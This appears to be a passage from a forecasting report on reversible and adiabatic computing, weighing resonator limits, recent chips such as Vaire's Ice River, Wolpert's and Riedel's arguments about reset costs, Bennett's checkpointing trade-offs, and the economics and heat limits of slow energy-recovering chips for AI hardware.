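DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none grew to a commercially useful size. DeBenedictis blames the power supply. The voltage ramps come from a resonator, which passes energy back and forth between an inductor (usually a coil) and the capacitance of the chip. A reversible chip needs roughly the same currents as a conventional one, so the inductors must store and return nearly all the energy the conventional chip would burn, a billion times a second for a gigahertz clock.

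A resonator's Q factor is roughly the energy it handles divided by the energy it loses. According to Frank, an adiabatic circuit's energy saving can't exceed the Q of its power supply. A resonator that Sandia designed and patented reached a Q of about 3,000, but only in simulation and with a simplified chip attached.

### Superconducting circuits and the refrigerator

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so they avoid one of the two losses in the ramp example. Researchers in Yokohama built a reversible superconducting adder in 2018. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a newer device, a memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip. It runs at about 4 kelvin (−269°C), and its developers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips.

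Cooling offsets much of that advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to a warm room, which reduces a million-fold advantage to about 14,000-fold. Real refrigerators need several times more work. The remaining advantage is still large, but it applies to one memory bit. A processor also needs logic, wiring and connections to its warmer surroundings, all of which give off heat.

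### Ice River

Vaire made its Ice River chip in an ordinary 22-nanometre CMOS process and tested it in 2025. One of the two figures it has published for the chip is that the resonator recovered about 50% of its energy. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* converts such percentages into a recovery factor, the energy of the logic signals divided by the energy lost in each cycle. A recovery of 50% gives a factor of 2, so the same work takes half the energy it would without recovery.

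The second figure is that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip, which makes it about 1.4 times as efficient. This figure is more useful for forecasting because a data centre pays for all the energy a chip uses, whatever the recovery rate in one part of it.

Vaire's goal is a 4,000-fold improvement, which is about 2,800 times Ice River's 1.4-fold gain, or 2,000 times the twofold gain implied by its recovery figure. By the company's formula, achieving the whole improvement through recovery would require recovering 99.975% of the energy, though lower voltages and better transistors could supply some of the gain. In the model by Frank and Edwards, the best adiabatic circuit is about 4,950 times as efficient as the conventional logic of 2022, and roughly 12-fold of that comes from ordinary progress and lower voltage. The remaining 400-fold gain would still require losing no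 more than 1/400 of the signal energy per cycle, whereas Ice River loses half.

After thirty years of prototypes, the chip shows that a standard factory process can produce a circuit with a net saving. It is very weak evidence about the next three orders of magnitude, because the resonators and leakage that hardly matter at a factor of 1.4 would determine whether a factor of 400 is possible.

### Newer devices, built and simulated

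The clearest measured result for AI comes from Raghav, Maheshwari and colleagues (2025), in *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip*. They built a chip with 16 artificial neurons in an old 130-nanometre process. The sizes of the capacitors in each neuron represent its fixed weights. A power supply whose voltage rises and falls smoothly charges the capacitors and then recovers energy from them. The chip sorted 8-by-8-pixel black-and-white images of arrows into four directions with more than 95% accuracy.

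The chip used between 2.1 and 6.8 times less energy than an equivalent conventional design. The team measured its own chip but simulated the conventional one. The measurements focused on the supply that drives the capacitors, while the parts that decide each neuron's output run on an ordinary supply. The chip also runs at 1 megahertz, nearly two thousand times slower than an H100. It computes with analogue voltages, so it demonstrates energy recovery more than reversible logic.

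DeBenedictis offers equations and simulations for a better resonator but has not built one. Its inductors would use a superconducting film that stores energy in the motion of its electrons instead of in a magnetic field, so designers could pack the inductors closely. One layer of this film could supply a chip the size of Horse Ridge, a controller for quantum computers that already runs at 4 kelvin and gives off at most 165 milliwatts. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI accelerator, would need hundreds of layers. DeBenedictis suggests stacking them with methods used for flash memory, but for now the proposal suits quantum computing much better than AI.

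*Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (Tang, Ray and Crutchfield, 2026) also reports only simulations. The device is a pair of coupled superconducting loops, each storing a bit in the direction of its magnetic flux. Earlier methods wait for the loops to settle after each step. Here the momentum of the changing flux carries the device to its next state, which makes it faster and more accurate without using more energy. The simulated operation is NAND (the opposite of AND), which loses information and so must use at least 0.35 kT of energy on average. The simulated gates typically use ten to a hundred times that. Such hardware would be very efficient but still subject to the Landauer limit.

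### Frank's earlier forecasts

Some of the dates Frank predicted for the end of conventional progress have already passed. In 2004 he put the practical minimum energy for switching a transistor at about 5 attojoules and expected the industry to reach it between 2008 and 2012. According to figures he later gave with Edwards, the industry reached it around 2022. His estimate of the energy was about right, but his date was at least ten years too early.

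In 2005 Frank wrote that conventional computing would stop improving at the device level by about 2015. Progress slowed but did not stop. The combined performance of the world's top 500 supercomputers had been growing about 460-fold per decade, and from 2013 it grew about 28-fold per decade. Much of the improvement came from better designs. Between 1997 and 2022, the energy efficiency of the leading supercomputer rose about 40,000-fold, with transistors contributing a factor of 200 and everything else another 200. Frank had allowed for some gains from specialised hardware, and anyone using his current roadmap argument to forecast AI compute should do the same.

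Frank's forecast for reversible computing itself was less accurate. In *Nanocomputer Systems Engineering* (2003), he expected it to become more cost-effective than conventional computing in about ten years, and 1,000 to 100,000 times more cost-effective by the 2050s. The first date passed with no commercial product, and in 2026 the best chips still save a factor of between one and seven. Frank stated that both predictions assumed engineers would make leakage small and keep it small as transistors shrank, and he warned that the advantage would disappear otherwise.

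## The view that reversible computing will save little in practice

David Wolpert, a physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks reusing a reversible computer wipes out its energy savings. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he points out that the computer must store enough information to undo its work, and that its owner has to erase this information and the old input before it can start another job.

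### Resetting the machine

The first half of this claim overlooks uncomputation. The second half is right, but its importance depends on the size of the input relative to the intermediate work. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, replies in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that most interesting computations use far more intermediate memory than input and output, often exponentially more.

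Matrix multiplication is the main operation in neural networks. Two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers hold 16 million bits. Each entry of their product is a sum of 1,000 terms and needs up to 26 bits, so the product holds another 26 million. Computing it takes a billion multiplications. Carlsmith cites a figure of 512 erasures per multiplication for an efficient conventional multiplier, which gives about 5 × 10^11 erasures in total. A reversible machine that erased every bit of input and output would need about 12,000 times fewer.

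A year before the interview, Wolpert had already accepted that a reversible circuit can clear its history of intermediate bits. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) explains that this takes about twice the gates and twice the running time, and leaves only the copy of the input to be reset. Wolpert's doubts come from comparing this circuit with an "all at once" device, which turns input into output in a single physical process tuned to the statistics of its inputs. Such a device has to release only the heat that corresponds to the information lost between input and output. The reversible circuit avoids that heat while computing but releases at least as much later, when it resets the input.

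The comparison is sound, but ordinary chips are not all-at-once devices. Suppose two bits are copies of one random bit. A device that acts on both together can erase them while dissipating as little as kT ln 2, because the pair has only two possible states. Two separate devices must each dissipate at least kT ln 2. The billions of gates in an ordinary chip act separately, so this kind of extra heat arises throughout the chip. Wolpert concedes that linking all the related parts of a large circuit would be hard and that reversible circuits do not need such links.

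Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound almost useless for analysing real computers, because finite speed, a repeating clock cycle and separately acting parts all force extra dissipation. Reversible logic avoids the extra dissipation from erasing related bits separately, but a reversible computer, like any other, still dissipates extra energy because it runs at finite speed.

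In *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026), Condon, Doty and colleagues, including Wolpert, say that a machine must dissipate energy when it overwrites old inputs, but can uncompute intermediate values if it has enough memory to hold them. This is close to Riedel's position, and it moves the dispute from energy to memory. They also say that distance can prevent uncomputation. If copies of a random bit are sent to two distant places, a machine at one of them cannot use the other copy to clear its own, so it has to erase its copy. Data centres constantly send copies of data between chips, and a reversible data centre would have to send information back to clear those copies or dissipate energy erasing them.

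*Thermodynamics of stochastic Turing machines* (2015) identifies another reason that resetting takes energy, for machines that drift forward at random, like the slower of Bennett's two idealised designs. Nobody knows exactly which step such a machine has reached, and returning it to the start removes that uncertainty. The energy required is tiny, because even among a billion possible steps the uncertainty is at most 30 bits.

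### Fewer checkpoints, more repetition

Bennett's original construction needs memory for the whole history of a computation. In *Time/Space Trade-Offs for Reversible Computation* (1989), Bennett divided the computation into segments and kept only some checkpoints, each a full copy of the machine's state at the end of a segment. The machine makes a checkpoint by computing forward from the previous one. To clear a checkpoint, the machine needs the previous one again, so that it can recompute the same state and cancel the copy.

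*An Analysis of Bennett's Pebble Game* treats this as a game of pebbles on a row of squares. A player may add or remove a pebble only on the first square or on a square whose predecessor holds a pebble. The game must end with one pebble, on the last square. With n pebbles for n squares, this takes 2n − 1 moves. The player fills the row, then works backwards, clearing every square except the last.

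With fewer pebbles, the player has to fill some squares more than once. Bennett's scheme that uses the fewest pebbles splits the computation into two halves. The machine computes to the midpoint, continues to the end, then repeats the first half to clear the midpoint, which makes three half-length runs. For 1,024 segments, the scheme repeats this halving ten times and takes 3^10, or 59,049, segment runs. Dividing the work into 32 blocks of 32 segments instead takes 63 block runs of 63 segment runs each, or 3,969 in total.

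| Scheme for 1,024 segments | Segment runs | Slowdown | Most checkpoints held at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every checkpoint | 2,047 | 2.0 | 1,024 |
| Two levels of 32 | 3,969 | 3.9 | 63 |
| Five levels of 4 | 16,807 | 16 | 16 |
| Ten levels of 2 | 59,049 | 58 | 11 |

Every repeated run also uses energy. If reversible gates used a hundredth of the energy of conventional ones, the two-level scheme would reduce the saving from 100-fold to about 26-fold. Ten levels of halving would leave less than a twofold saving.

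Bennett's scheme can run in time almost proportional to the original time T, growing as T^(1+ε) for any small ε. But Levine and Sherman showed in *A Note on Bennett's Time–Space Tradeoff for Reversible Computation* (1990) that the memory requirement then includes a factor of ε × 2^(1/ε). This factor is 2 when ε is 0.5, about 100 when ε is 0.1, and more than 50,000 when ε is 0.05. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* proves that no other strategy in the pebble game needs less memory than Bennett's, yet describes the amount as unacceptable. According to Condon and colleagues, it remains an open question whether another method could keep both time and memory within a constant factor of the original.

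Riedel told Open Philanthropy that Bennett's 1989 method makes a large computation at worst about "2-3X as slow", with only a modest increase in memory. The table does not support both claims together. A twofold slowdown takes all 1,024 checkpoints. Mixing the first two schemes to get a threefold slowdown still takes about 500, which is 5 terabytes for a program with 10 gigabytes of working data. With 63 checkpoints, the memory is easier to supply, but the slowdown is nearly fourfold.

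These overheads come from converting an arbitrary program, and some programs need no such conversion. Neural networks look to be among the easier cases. Their basic step multiplies a weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. A reversible circuit can compute the product, add it, and then uncompute it, because it still has the weight and the input. This does each multiplication twice but needs no checkpoints. The network loses information only when it rounds a total or replaces a negative total with zero, which in the matrix example happens once per thousand multiplications.

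This reasoning covers the arithmetic but not the movement of data through a whole network. There is little evidence about that movement, and the analogue, fixed-weight chip by Raghav and colleagues does not add much.

### The extra circuitry

Riedel also doubts that reversible logic is worth using while chips dissipate thousands of kT per operation, because other losses then far exceed the Landauer limit. Thornton (2026) answers in *RENESIS*, as Frank does, that an adiabatic gate that erases a bit loses its whole signal energy, not just kT ln 2. Resetting the input in adiabatic CMOS therefore dissipates more energy than Landauer's formula suggests, though conventional erasures dissipate about as much.

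RENESIS is a software tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into adiabatic ones and minimising their energy use. Thornton used it to compare published styles of adiabatic circuit by their switched capacitance, the capacitance a circuit charges in each cycle. On the 20 circuits Thornton used to develop the tool, the two fully adiabatic styles, 2LAL and S2LAL, needed on average 2.5 and 5 times the capacitance of the tool's standard style. On circuits set aside for testing, they needed 4.4 and 8.8 times as much. In 2LAL each value is available only briefly, so the circuit needs relay stages to carry data to later gates. S2LAL needs roughly twice as many devices per stage.

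Simpler styles need less capacitance but recover less energy. ECRL, one of the two leanest, loses about a tenth of the signal energy in every cycle, however slowly the circuit runs. Thornton also simulated the standard style at different speeds. The loss kept falling as a shallow circuit slowed, but in two deeper circuits it levelled off at about 6% of the switching energy, which would limit the saving to about 17-fold. Thornton has not established why the loss levelled off.

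All these figures come from models, and the capacitance ratios compare adiabatic styles with one another, so they do not give the overhead relative to conventional CMOS. Most adiabatic styles carry each signal on a pair of wires, which requires roughly twice as many devices than conventional CMOS needs. They also charge every signal in every cycle, while a conventional circuit loses energy only when a signal changes. If only a tenth of the signals change in each cycle, the adiabatic circuit must recover about 90% of its energy to break even.

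### Slow chips and cheap electricity

An adiabatic chip that runs s times slower loses about s times less energy per operation, until leakage takes over. But its owner needs s times as many chips to finish the same work in the same time. If the chips cost H at full speed and their lifetime electricity costs E, the total is

cost = s × H + E/s

In 2023 Epoch estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 and its electricity about $3,000, which matches drawing 700 watts for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose an adiabatic chip had the same costs at full speed.

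| Speed | Chips | Electricity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $30,000 | $3,000 | $33,000 |
| Half | $60,000 | $1,500 | $61,500 |
| One tenth | $300,000 | $300 | $300,300 |

Running chips more slowly saves money only when electricity costs more than the chips. Above that point, the cheapest choice is to run them √(E/H) times slower, where E is the cost of electricity and H is the cost of the chips. Even if electricity cost four times as much as the chips, the best speed would be half of full speed. In 2023 it cost a tenth as much, so a chip that used no electricity would be worth only $3,000 more than an H100 of the same speed.

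Newer prices give a similar result. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The B200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 1,000 watts. At the same rate, its electricity costs $4,400 over five years, or 11–15% of the chip's price. A slower chip also needs less cooling and power equipment. But if a data centre costs about $10 per watt to build, and the owner charges all of it to the first five years, construction and electricity together still cost less than half as much as the chip.

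However, chips sell for much more than they cost to make. The investment bank Raymond James estimated in 2023 that an H100 cost about $3,300 to manufacture, roughly as much as its electricity costs. If competition or automated production pushed prices down towards that level, slow reversible chips would be close to paying for themselves. For a long-range forecast, I expect such a fall in chip prices to matter more than the price of electricity.

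Power may also be scarcer than its price suggests. Condon and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. A company with money for chips may be unable to get a grid connection. Halving the speed of an adiabatic chip cuts its power to a quarter, so the same supply can run four times as many chips, which together do twice the work.

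The owner of a one-gigawatt site with a million chips could double its output by running four million chips at half speed, or by finding a second gigawatt and running two million at full speed. At $35,000 per chip, the slow option costs $70 billion more, or $70 for every watt it saves. A gas-fired power station costs a few dollars per watt to build. Slowing down therefore makes sense only if chips are plentiful and more power is unavailable at almost any price. A chip that saved energy at full speed would be far more valuable here, since a 1.4-fold saving like Ice River's would allow 40% more computing from the same power connection.

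### When heat is the limit

Frank argues that reversible computing has a larger advantage when engineers pack hardware densely in three dimensions. Frank, Knight and Margolus developed the idea in *Reversibility in Optimally Scalable Computer Architectures* (1998), and Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, extended it in *Engines of Parsimony* (2020). Devices fill a volume, but their heat must leave through its surface. If every operation releases a fixed amount of heat, the total rate of computing can grow only with the surface area, however many devices are inside.

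In a reversible machine, the heat per operation falls in proportion to speed, so the heat each device gives off per second falls with the square of its speed. The machine's total rate of computation can then grow as √(A × V), where A is its surface area and V is its volume. Earley derives this as an upper limit for both classical and quantum machines, and finds that only reversible ones can reach it.

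A stack of 100 conventional circuit layers with only enough cooling for one layer at full speed can do no more work than a single layer. With the same cooling, a reversible stack can run all 100 layers at a tenth of full speed, because each then gives off a hundredth of the heat. The reversible stack does ten times the work of one layer at full speed, but it needs 100 layers to do the work of ten, so stacking helps only if extra layers are cheap or if keeping the parts close together is very valuable.

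The case for reversible computing is stronger where manufacturers have already packed in more transistors than they can cool, because the extra hardware it needs is already there. Under Frank's projection for 2037, a conventional processor would have to slow down about sevenfold to keep its heat constant, but an adiabatic one that used the same energy at full speed would have to slow down only about 2.7 times, the square root of seven.

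Conventional circuits can also save energy by slowing down, because slower transistors work at lower voltages. Thomas Theis, a former director of physical sciences at IBM Research, reports in *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS* that careful studies in the mid-1990s found no advantage for adiabatic CMOS over conventional low-power circuits. He still argues that dramatic increases in clock speed will require energy-conserving circuits, but built from a new device that suits them better than the transistor. The mid-1990s studies conflict with the 100-fold advantage in Frank and Edwards's model, unless transistors have changed a great deal since.

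### Frank's own list of obstacles

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020*, Frank said that the biggest challenge was to understand the physics that links speed and energy loss in reversible devices. He knew of no fundamental limit to how far engineers could improve that trade-off, but thought there might be one. Known designs also need very precise engineering, and the field lacks suitable circuits, architectures and design software. Frank thought the transition might take decades even after researchers solve the fundamental problems.

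Frank also blames the slow progress on a lack of money. He estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, while conventional computing had received trillions. This makes slow progress weaker evidence that the idea is bad, but it also means that reversible chips have to compete with conventional chips from an industry with far more experience.

Design software may now be the easiest of these gaps to close. Thornton supplied the architecture and specifications for RENESIS, and an AI agent wrote most of its roughly 55,000 lines of code. That much software would take 14 to 37 person-years by a standard costing model, but the main development took weeks. Engineers would still need to build and test chips, and better software cannot settle the physics question that Frank put first.
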